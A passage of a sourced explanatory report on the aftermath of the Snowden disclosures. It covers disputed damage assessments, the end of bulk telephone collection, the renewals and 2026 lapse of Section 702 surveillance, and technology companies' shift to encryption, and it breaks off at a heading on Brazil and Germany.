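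Senior officials acknowledged the difficulty of establishing how much Snowden took. Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received documents from Snowden, quotes two of them in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said "we assume that he took" everything he could reach. Keith Alexander, then head of the NSA, said the agency could count only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded". Snowden told *Wired* in 2014 that he had taken far fewer files than officials claimed, and that he had tried to leave traces showing which files he had copied and which he had only opened. He has not published his own count.

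Some of the rival figures measure different stages:

| Stage | Public figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from classified networks | About 1.7 million | US officials in late 2013 and early 2014 |
| Removed from classified networks | About 1.5 million | House Intelligence Committee, 2016 |
| Given to reporters | 50,000 to 200,000 | Keith Alexander, 2013 |
| Given to Poitras and Gellman | About 50,000 | The journalists' published accounts |
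| Published or cited in the press by August 2016 | Fewer than about 1,500 | Calculated from the committee's "less than one-tenth of one percent" |

Each stage creates a different risk. Any government can read a published document. A document that only journalists hold is a danger if they publish it or a spy steals it from them. A file that Snowden copied and then destroyed might do no harm, but the agencies could not be sure he had destroyed it.

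### Two ways to assess Snowden's damage

The Defense Department assumed the worst and reviewed all 1.5 million documents. In its first assessment, dated December 2013, it called the damage to American intelligence "grave" and the scope of what Snowden had compromised "staggering". The South China Morning Post's *Pentagon report calls Snowden leak 'staggering' but lacks specifics* reported that the government released the 39 pages with the specifics removed. By June 2016 the department had narrowed its main worries to 13 high-risk issues, eight of them about military capabilities. The House Intelligence Committee wrote that American troops would face greater danger in a future conflict "if the Russian or Chinese governments have access to this information". This was a possible harm, and the committee did not publicly establish that either government had access.

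The intelligence agencies took a narrower approach and sorted the documents into three tiers. Tier One was whatever the media had disclosed, in whole or in part. Tier Two was unpublished material that Snowden would have collected along with the Tier One documents. Censors removed the description of Tier Three, which presumably covers the rest. As of May 2016 the agencies were still working on Tier One and had no plan to assess the others.

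Both methods are defensible. The Defense Department's review shows how bad the damage could be if a rival obtained everything. The agencies' review comes closer to what enemies certainly learned, but it would miss any harm from documents that a foreign service had obtained secretly. The committee complained that the agencies' assessment could not be complete and noted that, unlike earlier damage assessments, it did not examine Snowden's motives or whether he was a foreign agent.

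The committee nevertheless found that even the published documents had done "massive damage". It said that some disclosures had sped up existing trends that were weakening surveillance, and that others had caused the agencies to lose sources of intelligence that had saved American lives. Its review lists examples, but censors blacked out nearly all of them, so outside readers can see almost none of the evidence for the committee's conclusion.

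The cost is also hard to check. The committee wrote that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on repairs and would eventually spend billions. A 2015 study estimated how much the NSA and CIA would spend over two years to rebuild their ability to intercept communications, but the figure is redacted. The committee also counted better network security among the costs of recovery. Some of that spending fixed weaknesses that the NSA had before Snowden, so it seems wrong to attribute all of it to him.

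One clear exposure occurred in January 2014, when *The New York Times* posted an NSA document with faulty redactions that let readers recover an employee's name and a reference to the monitoring of al-Qaeda in Mosul. Snowden later acknowledged this as a failure in handling the documents. The incident showed that giving files to experienced journalists reduced the risk of accidental harm but did not remove it.

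### Gellman's rebuttal

Gellman replied to the committee in September 2016, when only its short summary was public. He acknowledged a stake in the dispute, since his stories were among the disclosures the committee condemned. He concentrated on the committee's six examples of Snowden's dishonesty, and found four false and a fifth hard to believe. For instance, the committee said Snowden had never earned a high school equivalency diploma. Gellman had seen the state's records, which showed that Snowden scored 3550 on a test with a pass mark of 2250 and received diploma number 269403 in June 2004. Gellman accepted that Snowden had lied about going away for epilepsy treatment.

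The full review, released that December, mentioned in a footnote that one of Snowden's associates claimed to have seen the diploma records. The committee answered that Snowden had written online in 2006 that he had no diploma, and that his later résumé said he had graduated from high school. These inconsistencies raise fair questions about Snowden's honesty but do not prove that the state's records were wrong. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported that Snowden dismissed the full review and cited Gellman's reporting in his defense.

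The committee was asking the public to trust its account of secret evidence, so the mistakes Gellman found in the part that outsiders could check are a reason for caution about the rest. They don't show that the damage was imaginary, and one of them, about whether Snowden finished high school, has no bearing on what the NSA lost. Gellman himself thought the disclosures had done some damage, but much more good.

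He also asked what should count as damage. After he reported that the NSA was tapping the links between Google's data centers, Google and other companies encrypted them, so the NSA probably had to seek more of that data through legal orders. An intelligence officer could reasonably count this as a lost capability, while someone who thought the tapping improper would call it a correction, even if they agreed on how much collection the NSA had lost.

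### Did terrorists change how they communicated?

Officials most often said that terrorists had learned from the disclosures how to avoid surveillance. Two private companies tested this in 2014 by studying jihadist encryption software, and reached different conclusions. Recorded Future, whose investors included the CIA-backed fund In-Q-Tel, found that three groups had released new encryption tools within three to five months of the first Snowden stories. Flashpoint Global Partners compared the timing of software releases and discussions of encryption in jihadist forums before and after June 2013, and found no clear change linked to Snowden. Al-Qaeda's supporters had been distributing their own encryption program since 2007.

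Flashpoint's comparison is more useful for judging cause because it includes the period before the leak. New tools that appeared soon after the leak might have come out anyway. But neither company could see private messages, so a target who read about PRISM and stopped using an American email service might have left no trace in a forum.

In June 2014, Admiral Michael Rogers, the new NSA director, told *The New York Times* that he had seen terrorist groups discuss the disclosures and change their behavior. He also said that nobody had heard him say the sky was falling. His account is direct evidence from someone with access to the intelligence, and it suggests that the losses were real but manageable. However, it is a general account, without specific cases that outsiders could examine.

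Defenders of the official assessments argue that they cannot publish such cases without making the damage worse. If the NSA announced that a group had gone silent after a particular news story, the group would learn that the NSA had been listening and that its new methods worked. Other targets might copy those methods. This explains why so much of the House committee's evidence is blacked out, and it makes official silence weak evidence against harm.

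Secrecy also makes mistaken claims hard to correct. For example, when the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board read the files on the telephone records program, it found that they did not support officials' claims about the program's value. A similar board could examine the losses attributed to Snowden without publishing the details. The House committee's conclusions deserve some weight because it had access to some of this evidence and members of both parties supported them. But its staff relied largely on briefings from the agencies, and no comparable independent review has tested the conclusions.

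Some officials softened their view over time. Eric Holder, who was attorney general when prosecutors charged Snowden, said on a podcast in May 2016 that Snowden had "performed a public service" by starting a debate that led to changes. He also said that the disclosures were illegal, had put some agents at risk and had harmed relations with other countries, and that Snowden should return to face the courts. Snowden's supporters often quote only the praise, but Holder's full answer is more useful because he considered harm and public benefit separately.

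### Did Russia or China obtain the archive?

If Russia or China has all 1.5 million documents, the Defense Department's worst-case assessment is a guide to the actual losses. Several officials and news reports have suggested that one or both governments have them all, but none has published proof.

In June 2013 *The New York Times* cited two unnamed Western intelligence experts who believed that China had copied the contents of laptops Snowden brought to Hong Kong, but the newspaper offered no forensic evidence. That October, Snowden said he had given all his documents to journalists in Hong Kong and had taken none to Russia. A heavily censored sentence in the House committee's review mentions drives he left behind when he fled, but the public text does not show who, if anyone, later gained access to them.

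In June 2015, *The Sunday Times* cited anonymous British officials as saying that Russia and China had decrypted the archive and that Britain had moved intelligence officers out of danger. One official told the newspaper there was no evidence that anyone had been harmed. The story wrongly claimed that David Miranda, Greenwald's partner, had visited Snowden in Moscow before British police stopped Miranda in 2013, and the newspaper later removed that line. Tom Harper, one of its reporters, told CNN that the article presented what they believed to be the British government's position, but he could not say how officials knew that the files had been decrypted.

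The House committee relied publicly on a remark by Frants Klintsevich, deputy chairman of a Russian parliamentary defense committee, who told NPR in 2016 that Snowden "did share intelligence". Klintsevich added that security services take information when they have the chance, which makes his remark sound more like an assumption about how spies behave than knowledge of what Snowden did. The committee also wrote that Snowden had been in contact with Russian intelligence services since reaching Moscow, but censors removed the supporting details. Such contact would be unsurprising for a former NSA contractor living under Russian protection, and it would not show that he had given them documents.

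The committee's wording is more cautious than its summary suggests. It wrote that it was unclear which documents were in foreign hands, and that the Defense Department had reviewed everything "out of an abundance of caution".

But a foreign service might not have needed Snowden's help. Several journalists in different countries held copies of the documents. In August 2013, British police seized an encrypted drive from Miranda. Officials said it held about 58,000 classified British documents and that he was also carrying a password for part of the drive. Russian or Chinese spies could have tried to steal a journalist's copy by hacking or burglary, and a successful theft might have stayed secret. There is no public evidence that this happened, but even a truthful denial from Snowden could not rule out that a foreign service obtained the archive.

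## What changed in US law, and why has Section 702 surveillance continued?

*The Guardian* published the Verizon order on June 5, 2013, and its first story on PRISM a day later. In 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records that the order had revealed. But surveillance under Section 702, the law behind PRISM, grew to nearly four times as many targets in 2025 as in 2013, and collection has continued even though the law expired in June 2026.

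### The end of bulk telephone collection

In August 2013 President Obama appointed five advisers, including a former deputy director of the CIA, to review the surveillance programs. The group reported in December that the telephone records had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that investigators could have got what they needed in time with ordinary court orders. It recommended leaving the records with the phone companies and, except in emergencies, requiring the government to get a warrant before searching Section 702 data for a particular American's messages. Congress acted on the telephone records within two years, but it has never required the warrant.

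The Second Circuit ruled against the telephone program in May 2015, less than four weeks before Section 215 was due to expire. Senate leaders wanted to renew the law unchanged but ran out of time, and it lapsed on June 1. Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day. The act restored Section 215 but banned its use for bulk collection, so each request had to name something specific, such as a person, an account or a device. It also let the FISA Court appoint outside experts to argue for privacy in important cases. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities*, the act also required officials to publish many of the surveillance statistics they had begun releasing voluntarily.

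The NSA stopped collecting in bulk that November and switched to a program in which it asked the FISA Court to approve each seed number. Phone companies then searched their own files and sent back records up to two hops away. In 2017 the program had only 40 targets, but the NSA still received more than 534 million call records. The next year it disclosed that some companies had sent records it had no right to receive. It could not separate these from the rest, so it began deleting everything it had collected under the program. It shut the program down in early 2019. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later reported that the program had cost about $100 million and had given the FBI new information only twice, leading to one investigation.

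Section 215 expired again on March 15, 2020. Both chambers passed versions of a renewal, but House leaders dropped the bill after President Trump threatened to veto it. He was angry about FBI surveillance of a former adviser to his 2016 campaign. For new investigations, the law went back to its narrow 1998 version. The NSA lost no bulk data because it had already given up the telephone program.

That September a federal appeals court in California ruled on the case of Basaaly Moalin, the San Diego man whom the telephone records had arguably helped the FBI find. In *United States v. Moalin*, the judges held that the bulk collection had violated FISA and wrote that it might well have been unconstitutional. But they upheld the convictions because the records had not tainted the evidence at trial. They also wrote that the classified file did not support any impression officials had given in public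 that the records were important to the case. The ruling came seven years after the first story and more than a year after the replacement program ended.

### Two renewals of Section 702

Congress renewed Section 702 for six years in January 2018. By then the NSA had stopped "about" collection, which acquired messages that mentioned a target's address but were not necessarily to or from the target, after telling the FISA Court that analysts had improperly searched upstream data for information about Americans. The 2018 act required the NSA to notify Congress before resuming "about" collection and required agencies to record every search term they used for an American. It also required FBI agents to get a court order to read the results of these searches in some criminal investigations unrelated to national security.

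Under those limits, the FBI still ran most of its searches without a judge's approval, and evidence of misuse accumulated. EFF (2023) reported on a newly unsealed FISA Court order describing repeated violations of the search rules over seven years. In one case, an analyst ran searches on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms were connected closely enough to foreign influence to justify the search. Agents also ran searches on people arrested during the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd and on suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol.

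When the 2018 renewal ran out, Congress first used the annual defense bill to extend Section 702 to April 2024. The House then came within one vote of requiring a warrant to search for Americans. The amendment failed on a tie, 212 to 212. The Senate passed the renewal without a warrant by 60 votes to 34, and President Joe Biden signed it on April 20, 2024. The new act lasted only two years. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) lists its main changes:

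- FBI agents had to give a written reason and get approval from a supervisor or FBI lawyer before searching for an American.
- The FBI could no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, except to meet its duties in litigation or to prevent death or serious injury.
- The Justice Department had to audit every FBI search for an American within 180 days.
- The government could use Section 702 to investigate the international drug trade.
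- More kinds of companies had to cooperate, including those with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Congress exempted hotels, homes, restaurants and community facilities.

The 2024 act restricted the FBI's searches but widened what the government could collect. In February 2025, the FISA Court rejected the agencies' first application to use Section 702 against drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not protect Americans clearly enough. It approved a revised version in April.

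### What the official figures show

The figures below come from ODNI's annual reports. The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November, so its 2025 figure covers December 2024 to November 2025.

| Year | Estimated Section 702 targets | FBI U.S.-person queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 89,138 | Not published |
| 2014 | 92,707 | Not published |
| 2015 | 94,368 | Not published |
| 2016 | 106,469 | Not published |
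| 2017 | 129,080 | Not published |
| 2018 | 164,770 | Not published |
| 2019 | 204,968 | Not published |
| 2020 | 202,723 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 232,432 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 246,073 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 268,590 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 291,824 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 349,823 | 7,413 |

The number of targets fell only once, in 2020, which ODNI attributes partly to the pandemic. It rose by about 20 percent in 2025, the first year of collection on drug trafficking, though officials have not published how much of the increase came from that collection. The number of people may be lower than these estimates, because the agencies count one foreigner with three email addresses as three targets if they have not connected the addresses.

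The FBI's figures fell for several reasons. The Dayton Daily News reported that the 2021 total was unusually high largely because of one investigation into attempts to hack critical infrastructure. In 2021 the FBI also stopped including Section 702 data in agents' searches by default, a change Congress made permanent in 2024. Officials now count each search term once a year, however often agents use it, and they recalculated the earlier years to match. Before that recalculation, the published figure for 2021 was about 3.4 million.

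Even with those qualifications, the FBI is clearly searching for Americans much less often. But the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used or approved 7,724 search terms identifying Americans to search the content of messages in 2025, up from 3,755 in 2023 and slightly more than the FBI.

The FBI also receives only a small part of the collection, namely messages from targets connected to its own full national security investigations. Those targets made up about 3 percent of the total in 2025, or roughly 10,600. Of the 7,413 search terms the FBI used that year, 3,934 concerned an American it was investigating, and 786 were mainly meant to protect the American they concerned, for example someone foreign hackers might attack.

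### The Hasbajrami ruling

The courts took 13 years to decide whether the FBI had needed a warrant to search stored messages for information about Agron Hasbajrami. Agents arrested Hasbajrami, a US resident, at a New York airport in 2011 on a charge of trying to support a terrorist group, and he pleaded guilty. He was already serving his sentence when the government told him that some of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. In 2019 the Second Circuit held that searching stored messages was a separate Fourth Amendment event from collecting them, so a judge had to consider whether the search was lawful even if the collection had been, according to Common Dreams' *Boosting Reform Calls, Judge Finds FISA Section 702 Backdoor Searches Unconstitutional*.

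In December 2024 Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall ruled that agents had violated Hasbajrami's rights. According to The Intercept (2025), they had searched for him dozens of times without a warrant. The government argued in effect that it could freely search whatever it had lawfully collected. Hall disagreed because the agents had never shown a judge any reason to look for Hasbajrami's messages in particular. But she allowed the evidence because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules of the time.

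The ruling gave critics their best legal argument for a warrant, but it changed little in practice. A trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. In March 2025, two months after Hall's opinion became public, the FISA Court approved search rules for another year without requiring a warrant.

### The unpublished ruling of March 2026

On March 17, 2026, the FISA Court approved Section 702 collection for one more year but criticized how the agencies were searching the collected data. The government has not released the opinion, so what is publicly known comes from press reports and senators' statements, which IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarizes.

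The dispute concerns software filters. An analyst who searched for a foreign target and got thousands of messages could use a filter to narrow them to those involving one American. Searching for that American directly would have required a written reason, approval and a record, but the agencies did not treat using the filter as a new search. The court reportedly ruled that filtering the results this way was a search for that person, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The Justice Department reportedly appealed.

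Uncounted searches raise a privacy concern and would also make the recent totals too low. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critic's article in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that the agencies could read Americans' messages through the filters without any audit. Nobody has published how often they did so. The FBI's drop from 57,094 searches to 5,518 is too large to dismiss on this ground alone, but part of it may reflect agents using filters instead.

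The 2024 act gave officials 180 days, until September 13, to declassify the ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions, but they missed the deadline. In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff complained that the administration appeared to be keeping Congress and the public uninformed until it had secured a renewal. The opinion was still secret in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Voters could read the statute but not the court's latest interpretation of it, as with the telephone program before 2013.

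Two days after the ruling, officials put the FBI's compliance with the search rules at 98.9 percent in *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet that does not mention the court's criticism. The Justice Department's inspector general had reached a similar figure in October 2025. But he had also found that the FBI's internal auditing office was understaffed and due to be merged into another division, and he would not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past". Compliance rates cover only the searches that auditors know about.

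### The oversight board since 2023

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could once have tested such claims independently. In September 2023 its three Democratic members, over the objections of its two Republicans, recommended requiring the FISA Court's approval for each search of Section 702 data for information about an American. In January 2025 Trump dismissed those three members, leaving only one member, too few for a quorum. Two of the dismissed members sued, and Judge Reggie Walton, who had led the FISA Court in 2013, ruled in their favor in May 2025. An appeals court put his ruling on hold.

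The board's staff continued to work and published a report on Section 702 in April 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), which favors renewal, summarizes its main findings. The staff learned of several threats that agencies had stopped with the help of searches for information about Americans. They put the FBI's compliance rate at 98.5 percent and worried that the new rules might be discouraging agents from making proper searches. They also reported that the Justice Department now agreed that using a filter counted as a search. The staff's findings deserve weight because they had access to classified information, but a staff report is a weaker check than the board's 2014 reports, which came from members of both parties who could publish their disagreements.

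### How Section 702 lapsed

The 2024 act was due to expire in April 2026, and Congress failed to agree on a replacement.

- April 17: Congress passed a short extension, to April 30.
- April 29: The House voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 until April 30, 2029. Its bill added monthly reviews of the FBI's searches and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules, but no warrant. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* notes that it also barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, an unrelated cause.
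- April 30: Congress passed another extension, to June 12.
- June 5: The Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House bill. Seven Republicans voted no.
- June 11: The House rejected a further short extension, 198 to 218.
- June 12: Section 702 expired at the end of the day, for the first time since Congress passed it in 2008.

The warrant dispute had made renewal difficult, but a personnel decision caused the lapse. Tulsi Gabbard resigned as director of national intelligence in May, and Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to fill in. Bloomberg Law's *Can the US Block Terror Plots With Lapsed Spy Power* (2026) reported that Democrats considered Pulte a loyalist who had used his housing post to launch investigations. They refused to extend Section 702 while he held the intelligence post. Jay Clayton replaced him in July.

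### Why collection did not stop

Congress prepared for a lapse by providing, in the law that created Section 702, that any order, authorization or directive already in force continues until its own expiration date. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the FISA Court's order of March 2026 lasts a year, so the government may keep collecting under it even though the statute no longer exists. The court still supervises the program, and companies keep their protection from lawsuits. If a company refuses to cooperate, the court can order it to comply and hold it in contempt. In 2008 the court interpreted similar language in an earlier law to mean that it could still enforce directives after that law expired.

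The authorization expires on March 17, 2027, by most accounts, though Senator Mike Lee said at a July hearing that it ends at midnight on March 16. Defense One (2026) asked whether agencies could add targets after the lapse. Clayton testified in November that the amount of foreign communications collected had not fallen substantially, but he warned that companies might start to resist.

If Congress does nothing by March, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target it monitors through American companies. It will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2025 it had 606 targets under such orders, compared with 349,823 under Section 702. The government could not meet this standard for many of its current targets, because it chose them for what they might know.

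In June, Republican senators Tom Cotton and Charles Grassley, who chair the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. An executive order could not easily replace Section 702, because FISA normally requires a court order for wiretapping inside the United States.

### The push to renew before January

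Democrats won control of both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take over in January. Two senior Democrats nevertheless want the outgoing Republican Congress to renew Section 702. Representative Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee, warned Republicans that they would get "a very different 702" next year, and Senator Mark Warner agreed that renewal would become harder. Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) reports that Himes told *Wired* he had seen no evidence of abuse under Trump, but that the FBI had closed the office that looked for it.

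If Congress renews Section 702, it will most likely do so through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Republican Senator Mike Rounds said Congress did not have two weeks to spend on surveillance alone. According to Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*, the House plans to sit until December 17 and the Senate until December 18. More than two dozen civil liberties groups objected to this approach in a letter on November 12 because members would have to accept or reject the whole defense bill, with no separate vote on a warrant requirement. They also argued that AI had made reform more urgent by making Americans' data cheaper to analyze.

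Trump has complicated the effort to renew Section 702 by saying he opposes it unless Congress also passes his elections bill. Senator Dick Durbin, the top Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, doubted that a renewal could pass this year. Wyden told The Intercept's Matt Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). On December 4 it was still unclear whether the defense bill would include Section 702.

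### Why did one program end and the other survive?

Officials usually say Section 702 has continued because it produces valuable intelligence. By the government's count, more than 60 percent of the president's daily briefing relies on information collected under it. That figure does not show how much the agencies could have learned in other ways, but the evidence that Section 702 is useful has always been better than the evidence for the telephone records program. Members of Congress ended the telephone program after independent reviewers had found it almost useless. Few of them, including the critics of Section 702, want to end Section 702 altogether.

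Intelligence value does less to explain why Congress has not required a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans, because a warrant rule would not affect the collection itself. Supporters of the present rules argue that a warrant requirement would block useful searches, since agents cannot show probable cause against the victim of a cyberattack. Critics usually respond by proposing exceptions for emergencies and for people who consent. In 2025 the FBI classed about a tenth of its search terms as mainly protective, so the argument about victims applies to a minority of its searches.

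The nationality of the targets probably matters as much. The telephone program collected Americans' records by design, and almost every voter was in the database. Section 702 targets foreigners abroad, who cannot vote and generally have no rights under the Fourth Amendment. Most American reformers accept this distinction. The groups that wrote to Congress in November asked for a warrant only for Americans' communications, so a German or Brazilian would gain no protection if Congress agreed.

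The rules on standing also protected Section 702, though less decisively. The Verizon order let the ACLU prove that the NSA had its records and win in an appeals court just before Congress voted. The challengers to Section 702 had no such proof when they lost at the Supreme Court in February 2013, just over three months before the first Snowden story. When Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, later sued over upstream collection, judges dismissed the case to protect state secrets. That left mainly criminal defendants such as Hasbajrami, who could challenge the surveillance only if prosecutors told them about it. But Congress, rather than a court, permanently ended the telephone program, and it could have changed Section 702 without a court ruling.

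Public indifference is the weakest explanation. In Pew Research Center polls from 2014, a little over half of Americans disapproved of the government's collection of telephone and internet data to fight terrorism. The poll question covered both kinds of surveillance, so the answers cannot explain why Congress treated them differently. Indifference may explain why few members expect to lose an election over the warrant issue, but the tied House vote in 2024 shows that many members cared about it.

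Expiration dates have helped both supporters and opponents of reform. In 2015 the deadline forced senators who opposed reform to accept the USA FREEDOM Act. With Section 702, party leaders have more often used deadlines to argue that there was no time for a warrant debate, then passed a short extension or attached one to a larger bill. That argument is weaker in the current dispute because the June lapse did not stop collection and the court's authorization lasts until March, so Congress has time to vote separately on a warrant requirement.

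## How did technology companies and foreign governments respond?

Technology companies and foreign governments could make some surveillance harder without waiting for Congress to amend Section 702. Companies encrypted traffic that the NSA had been able to read as it crossed their cables, and the European Union's highest court twice struck down the main agreement for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. Several foreign governments protested strongly, then passed laws that gave their own agencies similar powers.

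### What the companies encrypted

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each change the companies made after 2013 shut out different people, depending on where the keys were kept.

| Change | Who can no longer read the data | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted links between data centers | Anyone tapping a company's private cables | An order to the company |
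| HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic | Anyone tapping the line between a user and a website | An order to the website; usually, seeing which site a person visits |
| Encrypted phones | Anyone holding the phone without its passcode, including its maker | Getting copies from online backups; exploiting flaws in the phone |
| End-to-end encrypted messages | The company that carries them, and anyone tapping the line | Hacking a phone at either end; seeing who wrote to whom and when |

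*The Washington Post* reported in September 2013 that Google had approved a plan in 2012 to encrypt the links between its data centers and had sped it up in June 2013. The work was under way before the newspaper revealed MUSCULAR, the tap on those links. Yahoo announced a similar plan less than three weeks after the MUSCULAR story and finished by the end of March 2014.

Some companies had adopted HTTPS before Snowden's disclosures. Gmail had used it by default since January 2010, and Facebook had begun switching its users in late 2012. Yahoo Mail had not made it the default, which may have left its users more exposed to surveillance. According to one of Snowden's documents, the NSA collected 444,743 email address books from Yahoo and 33,697 from Gmail on a single day in 2012. When *The Post* asked about this in October 2013, Yahoo said it would turn on HTTPS for all its mail users by January.

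Smaller websites needed a cheaper way to encrypt their traffic. A site that uses HTTPS must have a certificate, a digital credential that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real site. Certificates usually cost money and took some skill to install. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service, began issuing them to the public free and automatically in December 2015. About 40 percent of page loads in the Firefox browser were encrypted that month. By February 2020, when Let's Encrypt issued its billionth certificate, the share was 81 percent. The project's founders had started work in 2012 and set up its parent organization in May 2013, before Snowden's disclosures, so it was not a response to them. Google also pushed websites toward HTTPS by ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in searches and, from 2018, labeling the rest "not secure" in its Chrome browser.

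In September 2014 Apple released iPhone software that tied the encryption of most stored data to the owner's passcode, so the company could no longer extract that data for the police. Google promised the same for Android phones but did not require it on most new models until late 2015. Apple's iMessage had offered end-to-end encryption since 2011. WhatsApp finished adding it in April 2016, for more than a billion users, and Facebook Messenger did not make it the default until December 2023.

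James Clapper said in 2016 that the disclosures had accelerated the spread of commercial encryption by seven years, a figure he attributed to the NSA. The agency did not publish its method, so the number is hard to assess. The timing of companies' encryption projects suggests that the disclosures sped up those already planned and pushed slower companies, such as Yahoo, to begin.

### Orders to the provider

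HTTPS and encrypted data-center links protect a message only while it is moving. An email provider normally holds the keys to the mail on its servers, so it can still read customers' messages and hand them over when the government serves a lawful order. PRISM works through such orders, which helps explain how the number of Section 702 targets could almost quadruple while most web traffic became encrypted.

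In 2007 the government ordered Yahoo to hand over the messages of foreign targets under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that preceded Section 702. Yahoo refused and fought the order in secret, arguing that it violated the Fourth Amendment. The FISA Court ruled against Yahoo in April 2008, and the government asked for fines starting at $250,000 a day. Yahoo began to comply and appealed, but lost again that August. The appeals court published a censored opinion in 2009 that did not name the company, and the public did not learn that it was Yahoo until June 2013.

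In October 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had built software the year before to search all its customers' incoming mail for a set of characters the government had specified. Yahoo called the report misleading. If Reuters was right, HTTPS would not have protected the mail, because Yahoo searched it on its own servers.

Companies also wanted to tell customers how many orders they received. Google had published transparency reports since 2010 but could not include FISA orders in them. It sued with four other companies, and a settlement in January 2014 let them publish the numbers in broad bands. For the first half of 2013, Google reported FISA demands for the content of between 9,000 and 9,999 accounts, and Yahoo between 30,000 and 30,999. These figures are further evidence against the "direct access" story, though they do not count the people who wrote to those accounts.

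### Pervasive monitoring as an attack

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers, writes many of the technical standards that internet traffic follows. In May 2014 it published RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014). The document set out a common position that mass surveillance is a technical attack, which the designers of IETF protocols should mitigate where possible.

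The introduction reproduced in the blog post *IETF's Habermasian Resolve to Work Against Pervasive Monitoring* (2014) defines pervasive monitoring as widespread and often covert surveillance that gathers content or metadata. Wiretaps are not new, but pervasive monitoring is distinct in being indiscriminate and large in scale. The engineers used "attack" in a technical sense that does not depend on motive. A protocol cannot distinguish a spy with a warrant from a thief copying the same traffic, so both can exploit any weakness left for either.

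The main practical requirement of RFC 7258, quoted in another blog post, *Pervasive Monitoring is an Attack* (2014), is that people writing new standards must be able to explain how they have considered monitoring and justify their choices. The RFC did not require anyone to encrypt anything. Its effect is visible in TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the encryption behind HTTPS. Older versions allowed a method in which a spy could record traffic for years, steal the website's long-term key and then decrypt everything. TLS 1.3 removed that method, despite objections from some banks that used it to inspect traffic on their own networks.

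The US government's standards institute also had to repair its reputation after the stories about Bullrun. It dropped the suspect random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, from a draft of its standard in April 2014 and from the final version in June 2015. In December 2015, Juniper Networks disclosed that an intruder had altered the software in its firewalls, some of which used the generator. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced one of the generator's fixed values, apparently in 2012, which would have let the intruder exploit the generator's weakness to decrypt customers' private connections.

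### The Apple and FBI dispute

The most public fight over encrypted phones began with a murder investigation. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with the police. The FBI recovered an iPhone that the husband's employer, the county, had issued to him. Apple gave investigators the online backups it had, but the latest was about six weeks old.

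The phone's software slowed repeated guesses at the passcode and could erase the data after ten wrong ones. On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a special version of the software without these defenses, so that the FBI could try every combination. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. Apple refused, arguing that Congress had never given courts the power to make a company build a tool to break its own product's security, and that other prosecutors would soon want the same tool.

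The FBI replied that it wanted access to one phone whose user was dead and whose owner had consented. Those facts made the request much easier to defend than bulk surveillance. Apple's concern about precedent was also reasonable, since prosecutors had already asked for its help with other phones, and a judge in Brooklyn denied one such request that month.

The courts never settled the question. A day before the hearing in March, the government said an outside party had shown it another way into the phone, and a week later it withdrew the case. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not fully explored its own technical options before going to court.

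### The lost cloud sales

American companies had told officials that their foreign customers would stop trusting them. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research group, predicted that US cloud computing firms would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. An analyst at Forrester, a research firm, thought the loss could reach $180 billion by 2016.

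Some customers left American companies. Germany's interior ministry announced in June 2014 that it would end a contract with Verizon, and Cisco reported a sharp fall in orders from several emerging markets in late 2013. But Amazon's cloud revenue rose from about $3 billion in 2013 to $12 billion in 2016 and $108 billion in 2024. According to Synergy Research Group, European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed near that level since.

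The companies might have grown faster without the disclosures, so their growth does not prove that they lost nothing. In 2015 the research group wrote that losses would probably exceed its original estimate. But these figures show no clear sign of a loss as large as Forrester predicted. Most customers seem either to have cared more about price and features than about surveillance, or to have had no comparable European service to move to.

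### Brazil and Germany

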